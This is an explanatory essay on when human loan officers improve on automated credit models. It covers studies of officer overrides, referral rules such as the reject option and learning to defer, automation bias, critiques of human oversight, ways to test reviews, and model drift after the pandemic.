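The model gives a loan amount and an interest rate even when it recommends refusal. The December draft used those rates, which were often very high, to estimate what the model would have earned. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that borrowers might not have accepted them. The later version assumes that if the company had refused these applicants, it would have lent the money to others at the going rate. This assumption is more realistic, and it was enough to put the officers ahead of the model instead of behind it.

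The value of an override is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and the latter is always an estimate. In this case, a reasonable change to one assumption shifted the estimate by more than the whole effect, so the lender should be wary of judging its officers by either average. Neither average deducts the officers' wages, so even on the better figures, the extra 1,044 yuan per loan has to cover the half-hour meeting and the rest of the review.

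Both versions also assume that the model's hypothetical loan defaults whenever the officer's real loan does, and this may matter more. Suppose the model recommends refusal, the officer lends 100 anyway, and the borrower defaults, costing the lender 60. Following the model's advice would have saved the 60. But if the model's suggested amount was also 100, the calculation assigns the model a loss of about 60 too, and the override appears to cost almost nothing. If the borrower repays instead, the officer has earned the lender 15 that refusing the loan would have missed, but the calculation assigns the model a similar profit, so the override appears to gain almost nothing.

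So the method mostly measures the officers' changes to loan terms and provides little evidence on whether they were right to overturn refusals. That fits the December draft, where differences in loan size accounted for 89% of the variation the researchers could explain in the officers' contributions, and whether the officer had overturned a refusal accounted for very little.

Miao Liu, who ran the loan-size simulation at another Chinese lender, made a related criticism in a 2026 discussion of the paper. A larger loan can itself cause a default. If an officer doubles a loan from 100 to 200 and the borrower can't keep up with the payments, the lender might lose 120. The calculation assumes that the smaller loan would also have defaulted, at a loss of 60, so only the other 60 is attributed to the officer. But if the borrower would have repaid the smaller loan, earning the lender a profit of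 15, the officer's decision cost 135. Liu objects that the assumption hides the most harmful overrides and treats the model's recommendations as though they contained no extra information about default.

Chen and colleagues respond in part by repeating the analysis on loans that did not default, where the assumption matters less. Most of the patterns still appear, but leaving out the defaults also removes the cases that worried Liu.

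The override condition suggests a simpler test. The lender could calculate its net profit on the refusals that officers overturned and compare it with what it would have earned by using the money elsewhere. The December draft reports that these loans made less profit than the ones that both the model and the officers approved, but they could still have been worth making. The company had brought officers back partly because the model was refusing so many applicants that the business could not grow. If the company had money and nobody else to lend it to, an overturned refusal only had to make some profit, but if it was short of money, the loan had to earn more than a loan to the next applicant would have.

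The data also leave out everyone the officers refused, including applicants the model would have approved. Liu points out that this could make soft information look more useful than it is. When officers hear something encouraging, they approve the loan and record what they heard, but the loans they refuse after hearing something discouraging never enter the study. Liu suggests counting the missing cases and comparing loans just above and just below the model's approval cutoff.

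The evidence that conflicts of interest harm decisions is stronger than the evidence that soft information helps. When Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would draw the same amount under the model's limit wherever that limit allowed it, three of the five soft-information effects lost statistical significance. The conflict-of-interest effects of hometown ties, remote customer officers and pressure from colleagues all remained significant. The researchers consider the assumption unreasonable because borrowers tend to draw more when their limit is higher, but a lender can have more confidence in findings that hold with or without it.

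An experiment could avoid much of this guesswork. In *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, Su and colleagues (2025) registered a trial that gives an AI assistant to randomly chosen loan officers and compares their performance with that of officers without the assistant and of the assistant alone. They also plan to check whether officers follow the assistant when it is more accurate and ignore it when it is less accurate.

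### Noticing when the model contradicts itself

An officer might also improve a decision without new information about the applicant, by noticing that the model's reasoning looks wrong. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) tested this in *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment on loan applications. Evaluators first decided on their own, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. They had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and some in each group saw the reasons behind the recommendation.

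The final decisions were better than either the evaluators' first decisions or the algorithm's in all four conditions. Evaluators had to disagree with the algorithm sometimes to improve on it, but those who disagreed too often made the decisions worse. Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from correcting a relatively small set of mistakes.

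Suppose the algorithm makes 10 mistakes in 100 decisions and all mistakes count equally. An evaluator who overrides 8 decisions, 6 of which were wrong, fixes 6 mistakes and adds 2, reducing the total from 10 to 6. A more suspicious evaluator who overrides 30 decisions might catch 9 of the 10 mistakes but would also reverse 21 correct decisions, raising the total to 22. The second evaluator catches more of the algorithm's mistakes but leaves the lender much worse off than the first does.

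The best overrides came when the algorithm's stated reasons seemed to contradict one another. For example, a model might recommend refusal while listing a long record of on-time payments and a low level of debt among its main factors. This gives the evaluator a specific reason to look again, though the recommendation may still be right, because a model can detect combinations that look odd to a person. However, Wang, Zhang and Lu found that differences between how evaluators and algorithms made decisions led to more disagreement without adding value.

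According to Lu, evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons did not override it much more often, but they chose their overrides better. Their partnership with the algorithm reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing bad approvals. Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, reports that showing the reasons made the partnership more valuable when evaluators had rich information and less valuable when they had little. This may be because an evaluator with a thin file has little to check the reasons against.

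A related experiment by Lu and Zhang (2025), *1+1>2?*, found that human evaluators significantly reduced defaults when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations, but added nothing to the machine's decisions when they had only one. With both, evaluators sometimes connected a factor the machine had highlighted with another they had overlooked, and used the combination to correct the machine. The results of the two experiments differ on whether people help when they have only one, so it would be risky to assume that showing an officer the model's reasons is enough.

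These gains came from careful reading, and they may be the easiest for software to reproduce. A lender could use a program to flag recommendations whose reasons conflict, then study the overrides that followed to learn what the model got wrong. If the same kind of contradiction keeps leading to the same mistake, fixing the model makes more sense than relying on an officer to catch it every time.

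### Whether soft information still needs a person

The strongest argument for loan officers is that some information reaches the lender only through human contact. Wang (2014), an economist drawing on a doctoral study of lending, argued that people could still outperform machines in this field. In Wang's view, loan officers were valuable despite their biases, even when competing with an automated model that had extensive hard information and repayment data.

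Since then, lenders have found ways to do without some of that contact. The share of American banks using AI rose from 14% in 2017 to 43% in 2019, according to *U.S. Banks' Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending* (2025). Banks that used it more also lent significantly more to distant small businesses, about which they had less soft information. These banks were evidently willing to lend without a local officer, though this doesn't show that the models judged those firms as well as an officer would have.

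Much soft information is soft only because nobody has recorded it. The comments that Chen and colleagues collected give some idea of what officers at the Chinese lender learned. One borrower had a pending lawsuit but was the plaintiff. Another's debts had risen because of a home renovation, now finished. A third paid suppliers on credit backed by money that customers owed, but the online credit report lacked the details of this arrangement. A fourth had a son willing to help with the interest.

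Court records would show who was suing whom, and the borrower could send in the renovation bills and the credit agreement. In these cases the model lacked a document, and the officer contributed by finding out that it mattered. The son's offer may not have existed until somebody asked, but a signed guarantee would make it hard information too.

Once an officer writes something down, a model can use it. Chen and colleagues had to turn the comments into data to study them, and Wu and colleagues used officers' written assessments to improve default prediction. A lender could therefore have an officer interview the applicant and write up what was said, then rerun the model with that information and follow its recommendation. The officer's tiredness or loyalty to an applicant from the same province would then have less influence on the decision. The soft-information argument supports this arrangement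 as much as it supports giving the officer the final decision.

If the model made decisions using officers' comments, officers would soon learn which comments lead to approvals. At the Chinese lender, they wrote comments to justify their own decisions. If a comment about family support lowered the model's estimate of default risk, an officer who was behind on approvals would have a reason to report family support more often, and a pattern that predicted repayment in the old comments might mean little in the new ones. The officers' conflict of interest would then affect the evidence instead of the decision. Paying officers according to how the loans turn out would help whether the officer or the model decides.

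A lender can also check how much new information its officers contribute by training a simple model to predict their adjustments from the file alone. If this model could reproduce 95 out of every 100 adjustments, those 95 would probably owe little to soft information. They might correct a regular flaw in the main model, which the lender should then fix, or they might just be habits. The officers would not be redundant, though, because the other five adjustments could be the ones where an officer had learned something important. A high rate of successful prediction doesn't show whether those five improved the decisions, so the lender would have to look at how the loans performed.

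Software can now ask applicants questions too. The system that Allica began testing in 2026 asks them for missing information, and a language model could presumably ask about a lawsuit or a jump in debt. A loan officer can still visit a workshop to see whether the machines are running, but a lender that meets its applicants online gives up that advantage.

People may also respond differently to a person than to a machine. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment on investment advice in which Yang and colleagues (2025) found that involving a human adviser did not improve the quality of AI-based advice but made customers trust it more and follow it more often. A borrower might similarly tell an officer about an illness or a family quarrel that they would not mention to a chatbot. However, trusting advice is different from volunteering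 bad news, and some applicants might find embarrassing facts easier to type.

Language models may also make human contact more valuable by making written applications less informative. In *From Signal to Noise*, an experiment described in *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu, Dhillon and colleagues had 59 professional evaluators assess 1,000 microloan applications. They varied the share written with a language model from none to 75%. When the share was between 15% and 30%, evaluators approved more of the qualified borrowers and default rates did not change, perhaps because the tools helped good applicants explain themselves. At 60% to 75%, the applications became so alike that evaluators could learn much less from them about who would repay. The evaluators put in less effort and became more cautious, and the loans they approved performed worse.

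A model reading the same applications would face the same problem, because the information is not in the text. An officer can recover some of it by asking a follow-up question the applicant has not prepared for, or by phoning a supplier the applicant mentions. Software may learn to do this too, but applicants and suppliers would have to be willing to answer it.

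## Choosing the cases for human review and keeping the review effective

Officers' time costs money, so a lender that keeps officers has to decide which applications they will see. Lenders commonly send them the ones near the cutoff, as in the German traffic-light system described earlier. A yellow light in that system means it has reached no clear recommendation, and the analyst can then decide largely independently of it (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025, *Crediting Humans*).

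### The band around the cutoff

Machine-learning researchers call the formal version of this practice the reject option, which lets the model pass a case on instead of deciding it. The best-known rule for using it is Chow's rule, from 1970. As Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) explain in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a correct decision usually has no cost, a mistake has some cost, and passing a case on has a fixed cost in between. The model should pass a case on whenever the expected cost of its own best decision is higher than that fixed cost.

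The lender from the earlier examples gains 15 on a good loan and loses 60 on a bad one. If it approves an applicant with default probability p, its expected cost from mistakes is 60p. If it refuses her, the expected cost is 15(1 − p), the profit it may be forgoing. The model picks the cheaper of the two, so with a review cost of c, Chow's rule is to refer the case if:

min(60p, 15(1 − p)) > c

Both costs equal 12 at the 20% cutoff, and the smaller of the two is below 12 everywhere else. So if a review costs more than 12, the lender should refer nobody. If it costs 9, the lender should refer applicants between 15% and 40%, and if it costs 6, those between 10% and 60%. The band extends further above the cutoff than below it because bad approvals cost four times as much as wrongful refusals, so the expected cost rises steeply up to the cutoff and falls slowly after it. A bank that uses a symmetric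 band, such as five points either side of the cutoff, is therefore not following Chow's rule.

The rule assumes that p is the true probability, but every credit model only estimates p from data. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that the rule is not appropriate in that situation. They prefer a method that sets the band from the model's measured record of correct and mistaken classifications. The rule also assumes that passing on any case costs the same, but officers judge some cases better than others.

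### Comparing the officer with the model

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, drop the assumption of an equally good reviewer. Their method, called learning to defer, compares the two decision-makers on each case. With the cost of a review included, the criterion is to refer a case if:

model's expected loss − officer's expected loss > cost of review

Madras and colleagues prove that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's loss is constant. In their example, a model is bad at spotting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at it, the model should make the diagnosis despite its uncertainty. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives a common formula for the penalty for deferring, which adds a penalty when the expert is wrong to a fixed penalty for consulting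 the expert at all.

Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a year and has 5,000 hours of officers' time for reviews. Each review takes half an hour, so the officers can review 10,000 applications. Each review costs 1. The table shows losses per application relative to a decision-maker who is always right.

| Applications | Number | Default probability | Model's decision | Model's expected loss | Officer's expected loss | Gain from review, after its cost |
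|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly safe | 60,000 | 4% | Approve | 2.40 | 2.40 | −1.00 |
| Full files near the cutoff | 10,000 | 18% | Approve | 10.80 | 11.25 | −1.45 |
| Thin files | 10,000 | 28% | Refuse | 10.80 | 7.80 | +2.00 |
| Clearly risky | 20,000 | 60% | Refuse | 6.00 | 6.00 | −1.00 |

The full files contain a lot of data. Officers refuse 30% of these applicants because of alarming figures that the model has already taken into account, so the people they refuse are no riskier than the rest. The expected loss is 10.8 for each approval and 12.3 for each refusal, so the average is 0.7 × 10.8 + 0.3 × 12.3, or 11.25. The thin files contain little data, but officers can phone these applicants and distinguish the 40% who have a 10% chance of default from the 60% who have a 40% chance. They approve the first group, at an expected loss of 6 each, and refuse the second, at 9 each, so the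 average is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 9, or 7.8. Officers agree with the model on the clear cases.

If the lender refers everyone between 15% and 25%, the full files take up all the officers' time and the lender is 14,500 worse off than with no review. If it refers the thin files instead, it gains 20,000. Widening the band to 30% takes in both groups, which is twice as many cases as the officers can handle. If the lender picks among them at random, it gains 2,750. Chow's rule doesn't help it choose between the two groups either, because the model's expected loss is 10.8 in both.

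Hiring more officers would not make the full files worth reviewing. When officers' time is limited, the lender should also rank cases by the gain per hour of review. A half-hour call that gains 3 is a better use of time than a two-hour workshop visit that gains 5.

I made up these numbers, but the pattern has some support. The car lender's officers fell furthest behind the model on complex loans, and extra discretion over trade credit helped only with customers who had little public information about them. Experiments by Madras and colleagues show that a weaker decision-maker can still be worth consulting. In one, they predicted whether defendants would reoffend, using a model and a simulated decision-maker that had information the model lacked. To make the simulated decision-maker less reliable with younger defendants, they flipped its decisions about them with 30% probability. It was less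 accurate overall than the model, but the most accurate system used both and learned to refer older defendants to it more often than younger ones. A real officer's weaknesses are harder to learn because they may change from month to month and don't follow a rule that a researcher wrote.

### What makes a case hard

Advice to send hard cases to people is incomplete, because a case can be hard for reasons that call for different responses. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the link between the data and the outcome, from novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training data.

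A case may be ambiguous because the file lacks an important fact, and an officer who can find that fact will help. It may also be ambiguous because the model is too simple to capture a real pattern, in which case the lender needs a better model. Some ambiguity comes from chance. If two shop workers have the same income, debts and prospects, an officer can't learn from an interview which of them will fall ill next year.

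Unusual applications are easier to miss than borderline ones. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that the most common type of model, which includes logistic regression and decision trees, learns how data relate to outcomes but not which data are usual. Such a model could give a 3% default probability to an applicant unlike anyone in its training data, and she would not be reviewed if officers saw only cases near the cutoff. The lender therefore needs a separate check that compares each application with the training data. An officer may well judge such a case better than the model, but this isn't guaranteed, because the officer may never have seen one like it either.

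The lender also has to find out where its officers are better than the model, which means sending them some cases before it knows whether they will help. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that earlier research mostly ignored the cost of consulting experts during this learning phase. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for research on referring suspected fraud, reports finding no method that could respect a limit on each reviewer's caseload, and offers some simple baselines instead. One takes the riskiest cases that the model has not already declined and assigns them to reviewers at random until the reviewers have no time left. Another first predicts which mistakes each reviewer is likely to make on each case.

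Reviewers who see only referred cases will miss problems in the rest, so some review should cover cases the referral rule doesn't select. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for American food-assistance payments. When AI flagged 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions met the study's target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it when ordinary review of other cases was added. Even when AI flagged all detectable errors, adding ordinary review raised the number from 21 to 27. The simulation's detection and correction rates are assumptions, so it supports reviewing unflagged cases more strongly than it supports these exact figures.

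### How review becomes a formality

Referring the right cases achieves little if the officer accepts whatever the system recommends. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when an officer approves a loan the system has cleared without noticing that the payslip belongs to someone else. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when an officer refuses an applicant over a debt that her documents show she has repaid.

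How strong automation bias is in professional work remains uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. But *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, and all four tested experts on tasks from their own jobs. Several of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Loan officers are more like the experts, at least while they have enough time and a reason to care about the answer.

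Many reviewers don't have time to examine each case carefully. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical reviewer at a finance company who checks about 300 of an AI agent's proposals a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 96 seconds for each. Effort also matters, as it did in the labeling experiment. Agreeing usually takes one click, while an override may require a written reason and a supervisor's signature. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to document their reasons for agreeing as well. Targets add to the pressure, as they did at the Chinese lender whose officers made worse decisions when they fell behind their colleagues.

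Even an officer with plenty of time may agree with the model to avoid blame. Suppose a phone call convinces an officer that an applicant the model refused has only a 10% chance of default. Approving her is worth 7.5 to the lender on average. If the officer approves her and she repays, probably nobody will notice, but if she defaults, the file will show that the officer overruled the model. If the officer lets the refusal stand, no one will learn whether she would have repaid. An officer who wants to avoid blame will therefore leave refusals alone and override the model only to turn approvals into refusals.

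Loan officers' skill can also fade. People learn what an ordinary file looks like by handling routine cases, and automation leaves them with the unusual ones. A lender might not notice the decline for years if its current officers learned the job before it introduced the model.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

These problems lead some critics to reject human oversight as a safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty of them restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches depend on people being able to catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that most of the evidence shows they can't.

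Green doubts that the usual remedies work. American judges already have the authority to override risk scores, and they often use it to detain people whom the score would release. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green also objects that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

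Green concludes from this that oversight policies do harm. The promise of a human check makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt, and the person operating it gets blamed when it fails. When Detroit's police arrested a man after a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, though the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that people can perform the planned oversight. If nobody trusts a tool without frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

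Much of this applies to lenders. A bank that expects its officers to reverse a fifth of the model's decisions should ask why it uses that model. Green's scheme would probably leave most consumer lending decisions to the model. It favors algorithms where they are well tested and the decision calls for little discretion, and Green warns that too much human involvement in such cases could make decisions worse.

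The argument about mismatched skills is weaker for credit because it assumes that the reviewer has to judge the forecast as a whole. The officer with the thin files only had to learn something the model didn't know. In response to a similar point, Green argues that people are bad at weighing an algorithm's advice against other considerations, and that an agency should build whatever is missing into the algorithm. A lender can do that for facts that come up often, but it can't anticipate every fact that an applicant might mention on the phone.

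### When screeners noticed bad scores

The best evidence that trained staff can resist wrong scores comes from a software fault in a child-welfare system. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving a risk score from 1 to 20 to the hotline screeners who decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. The county later discovered that the software had miscalculated some inputs, so screeners had seen scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners saw with the ones the model should have produced.

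Some reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15 had a higher true score. Screeners sent almost 60% of these for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others in that range. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group, compared with 15% of the rest, which suggests that the screeners had noticed real risk.

The results were less clear for scores that were too high. The system marked the riskiest reports for mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. Screeners investigated 66% of all marked reports and 57% of those marked by mistake, so they overrode mistaken marks only somewhat more often than marks in general. For overestimated scores below the top range, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such strong pattern.

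Green mentions this study as an exception, and conditions in Allegheny County explain much of why it was one. The screeners heard the call and could still find the correct information in the county's records. They had also learned the job before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether later recruits would do as well. The study examined an unplanned fault after the fact, so it can't separate the effects of these conditions.

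The screeners were also correcting bad inputs, which is a different task from improving on a forecast made with good ones. The closest match in lending is correcting a credit file that contains a stranger's debt or leaves out a repaid loan. An officer has a fair chance of catching such errors with the applicant's documents, but almost none with only the score or a summary that draws on the same faulty data.

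### What shapes an officer's influence at German lenders

Züger and colleagues studied these working conditions in consumer lending. They held a roundtable with 13 experts, then 13 interviews with 19 experts. Ten worked for lenders, and the others came from organizations such as the credit bureau Schufa, the financial regulator BaFin and debt advice services. The study covers loans of up to about €1 million. The researchers used the transcripts to model who does what in a lending decision and to identify the factors that affect the people involved.

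Some of these factors concern the staff, such as an analyst's freedom to reassess a case and contact between front-desk staff and the applicant. Bonuses also matter, because an employee whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts is likely to be more cautious than one whose bonus depends on loan volume. The study also points to "error culture", meaning what a bank counts as a mistake, how it punishes mistakes and whether staff can criticize the system openly. Other factors concern the technology, such as the quality of the data, whether the entry form can represent unusual circumstances, and whether the bank records and learns from the system's mistakes.

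Many employees misunderstood the system. Some who used it every day called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules. During a review, an officer who believes the system makes subtle judgments may look for a hidden reason behind a refusal when the rules just don't cover the applicant's situation.

The interviews contain several such situations. One man had accepted a severance payment that would comfortably support him for the ten months until his pension began, but the system treated him as having no income. In another case, an employee processed a home loan by hand for parents on parental leave. Züger and colleagues propose adding a "special case handling" role for this work to the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues list. The person in this role recognizes cases that the system cannot represent and handles them through another process. They also propose widening the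 resilience role, which covers taking over when a system fails, to include cases that a working system hands over because its prediction is uncertain.

Employees who look for special cases can catch applicants a referral band would miss. The man with the severance payment might get a red light, well outside the yellow band, and would depend on an employee noticing his case. But employees' freedom to use their own judgment can also hurt applicants. One adviser described credit staff who turned down a sound business customer because the bank had once had a default in the same industry.

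The study did not measure whether any of these decisions turned out well. Its experts valued human experience highly, but many of them work in the profession they were describing. The study is a good guide to what a lender should check about its own review, but the lender still has to find out whether the review works.

### Testing a review

A lender can test whether officers are paying attention by adding files with known faults to their queue and counting how many they catch. The fault might be an income with an extra zero or a debt under another person's name. This works quickly and needs no repayment data. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used the method on an AI reviewer that was checking AI-written drafts. The reviewer caught about a third of the planted defects when it could look up only one figure per draft, and all of them when it could look up nine. This isn't direct evidence about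 people, but a lender could use the same design to measure how its officers' catch rate changes with the time they have.

Planted errors don't test whether an officer would catch faults that the tester didn't think of, or how well the officer judges risk. The lender has to include clean files too, or an officer who objects to everything will get full marks. It also needs to plant enough errors to measure the catch rate precisely, because an officer who catches 15 of 20 might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

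To test whether officers are relying on the model's recommendation instead of their own judgment, a lender can have a second officer decide the same application blind, without seeing the model's output or the first officer's answer. If blind officers refuse 25% of the applicants whom the model approves, and officers who see its recommendation refuse 2%, the recommendation strongly influences their decisions. The lender also needs to compare pairs of officers who are both blind, because two people will disagree about some applications even when no model is involved.

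The test does not show who was right. Officers may be agreeing with the model because it is better than they are, which is what the lender wants. In a variant of the test, the same officer decides before and after seeing the recommendation. The lender can then count how often an officer starts with the right answer and drops it after wrong advice, a measure described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology. It can take years to learn whether a lending decision was right, so the measure works best on old loans with known outcomes or on planted errors. According to Green, deciding first can also improve the final decision, so a lender might keep the practice after the test.

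A lender can check whether overturning refusals makes money by comparing the default rate on those loans with the cutoff. This takes a long time, and the result is unreliable when there are few loans. If an officer overturns 40 refusals and the true default rate is 20%, the lender should expect 8 defaults but could easily see 5 or 11.

Tracking misses every override in which an officer refuses someone the model would approve, because refused applicants leave no repayment record. Lenders sometimes fill this gap with reject inference, which assigns estimated outcomes to refused applicants. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that a version of this improved a scoring model on real lending data. But an estimated outcome is a poor basis for judging an officer, since it comes from the kind of data the officer may have had good reason to distrust. To get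 real outcomes, the lender would have to approve a small random share of the applicants its officers wanted to refuse. Tracking overrides also misses the model's mistakes that officers let stand, so the lender should audit a sample of cases where the officer agreed with the model.

The easiest way to check whether officers are reviewing cases properly is to compare their override rates. If the lender assigns cases at random and one officer overrides 1% of them while colleagues override 10%, a manager has a reason to ask why. The comparison can also reveal an officer who only changes approvals to refusals. But the rate does not measure the quality of the reviews. An officer with few overrides may be careless or may have had a run of cases that the model got right. If the lender sets a target rate, officers can meet it by reversing decisions at random.

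To find out whether the review as a whole is worth its cost, which none of these tests shows, the lender can let the model decide a random share of the cases it would normally refer. The lender can then compare the profit from the two groups without guessing whether refused applicants would have repaid, because a refused applicant brings in no profit either way. Züger and colleagues call for such comparisons between full automation and partial oversight.

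Smaller effects need larger tests. In the example with 100,000 applications, about 400 reviewed thin files would be enough to measure the officers' gain of 3 per file to within 1.5. Detecting their loss of 0.45 per full file would take about 28,000 files in each group, or more than five years of applications.

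## When economic conditions change faster than the model

A test that needs five years of applications assumes that borrowers and the economy stay much the same over that time. A credit model relies on a similar assumption because it learns from records of past borrowers. Distribution shift is a change in the world that makes those records a poor guide to new applicants. One argument for keeping loan officers is that they can notice such a change and respond before the model does.

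### How a model goes out of date

Suppose 10% of past borrowers with a credit score of 650 defaulted, so a model gives new applicants with that score a 10% default probability. If the lender starts receiving more applicants with scores of 600, the model's estimates can still be accurate, and the lender will refuse more people. But if people with a score of 650 start defaulting 15% of the time, the model's 10% estimate is too low. Statisticians call the first change covariate shift and the second concept drift. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) recommends checking whether a different mix of applicants explains a drop in a model's performance before concluding that the model is at fault.

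Concept drift is expensive because the lender learns about it late. A loan made in January may not default until the following winter, and by then the lender has made another year of loans using the same estimate.

The pandemic changed what an American credit score meant. Many borrowers could pause their payments through forbearance, and credit reports treated them as if they were still paying. Scores rose by an average of 14 points for homeowners who paused their mortgages and 7 points for other borrowers, according to Surane's *Fed: Almighty credit score isn't as reliable POST-COVID*. But Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, attribute most of the increase to people using less of their credit card limits, and find that forbearance mainly kept scores from falling.

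The credit bureau TransUnion found that people who took out a personal loan in 2021 after their scores had recently risen fell behind about as often as earlier borrowers with scores 25 points lower. For car loans, the difference was 10 points, according to Auto Remarketing's *TransUnion study*. A lender that required a score of 660 for a personal loan was therefore accepting some borrowers who were as risky as earlier borrowers with a score of 635.

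TransUnion, which has an interest in defending scores, says they still ranked borrowers well. If so, the lender's estimates were too low but in roughly the right order, and the lender could fix much of the problem by adjusting the probabilities or the cutoff. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) checks separately for worse ranking and miscalibrated probabilities because they require different repairs.

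The default figures can mislead. In late 2023, 15.2% of the car-loan debt owed by Americans with scores below 620 was at least 30 days late. In *The Effects of Credit Score Migration*, Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024) calculate that the share would have been 10.4% if everyone had kept their score from the end of 2019. Many people had moved out of the lowest group, and those who remained were riskier on average. Cars also became more expensive, and monthly payments on car loans rose by nearly 30% between 2020 and 2023. In *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates*, Adams, Barnes and colleagues (2025) name this rise as another cause of late payments.

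A model can also go out of date without a sudden shock. *Model Stability and the Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (An, Deng and colleagues, 2012) fitted models to mortgages from 2003 and used them to predict defaults on subprime mortgages from 2006. The models could predict over 40% fewer defaults than occurred, even when given the actual path of house prices.

Lenders can make a model less accurate by changing how they screen borrowers. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) found that as lenders sold more of their loans to investors, a default model predicted too few defaults among borrowers for whom soft information mattered most. This was probably because lenders that planned to sell a loan had less reason to collect such information. A bank that dismisses its loan officers could have the same problem, since its model was trained on borrowers those officers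 had screened.

### Car loans before and after the pandemic began

Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, tested whether officers coped better than automated systems when economic conditions changed. American lenders that sell car loans to investors through public markets must report each loan, including whether a person or an automated system approved it. Khoei used these reports for 4.45 million new-car loans made between 2018 and 2022.

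Lenders usually automate the straightforward applications and give officers the difficult ones, so a simple comparison of default rates would be unfair to the officers. Khoei avoided this problem at two lenders, Nissan Finance and Volkswagen Financial Services, by comparing loans just above and below certain credit scores. The share of loans approved automatically jumped by 16 to 24 percentage points at a score of 720 for Nissan, and at 660 and 700 for Volkswagen. A Nissan borrower with a score of 721 is much like one with 719 but was more likely to get an automated decision, so the difference in defaults across the threshold gives an estimate of the effect of automation. Repeating the comparison for later loans shows how the pandemic changed that effect.

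The table gives the results for about 180,000 loans within 20 points of a threshold. The middle columns are in percentage points.

| Default within | Automated minus officer, before the pandemic | Change after it began | Average default rate, all loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | +1.3 | +3.6 | 0.3% |
| 24 months | +0.5 | +9.1 | 1.4% |
| 36 months | +1.6 | +14.3 | 2.7% |

None of the differences before the pandemic is statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to detect an advantage as small as the 1.6 points in the randomized car-loan experiment, so officers and automation may not have been equally good. The changes at 24 and 36 months are significant at the usual 5% level, and the change at 12 months only at the 10% level.

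The estimated changes are too large to apply to automated loans in general. Khoei's averages imply that about 41% of the later loans near the thresholds were automated and that about 0.6% of all the later loans defaulted within 24 months. If automation had raised the default rate by 9.1 percentage points across all automated loans, the overall rate would have been above 3.5%. At best, the estimate applies to the small group of loans that were automated only because the borrower's score was above the threshold. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that puts it anywhere from about 1 to 17 points. The study is therefore stronger evidence that automated loans did relatively worse than it is of the size of the difference.

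After the pandemic began, officers made smaller loans than the automated systems did, and lent less relative to the value of the car. They also seem to have set shorter terms, but that difference is not statistically significant. Khoei attributes this caution to officers discounting inflated scores and expecting layoffs in the hardest-hit industries. This is plausible, but the data include only the terms of each loan, not the officer's reasons. The estimated differences are again so large that they are hard to believe. The gap in the loan-to-value ratio is 57 percentage points, when the average ratio was 102%.

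Khoei also compared lenders that automated almost everything with mixed lenders, which used both methods. Relative to the mixed lenders, the fully automated lenders' 12-month default rate rose by 1.2 percentage points and their 36-month rate by 2.6 points. Borrowers with low credit scores accounted for most of the 12-month increase. These estimates are more believable, but the two kinds of lender had very different customers. Before the pandemic, 2.2% of loans at the fully automated lenders defaulted within 36 months, compared with 8.3% at the mixed ones. Government relief may have helped the mixed lenders' riskier borrowers more, which would make the automated lenders look worse. Khoei adjusts for income and credit score, which should remove some of this difference but perhaps not all.

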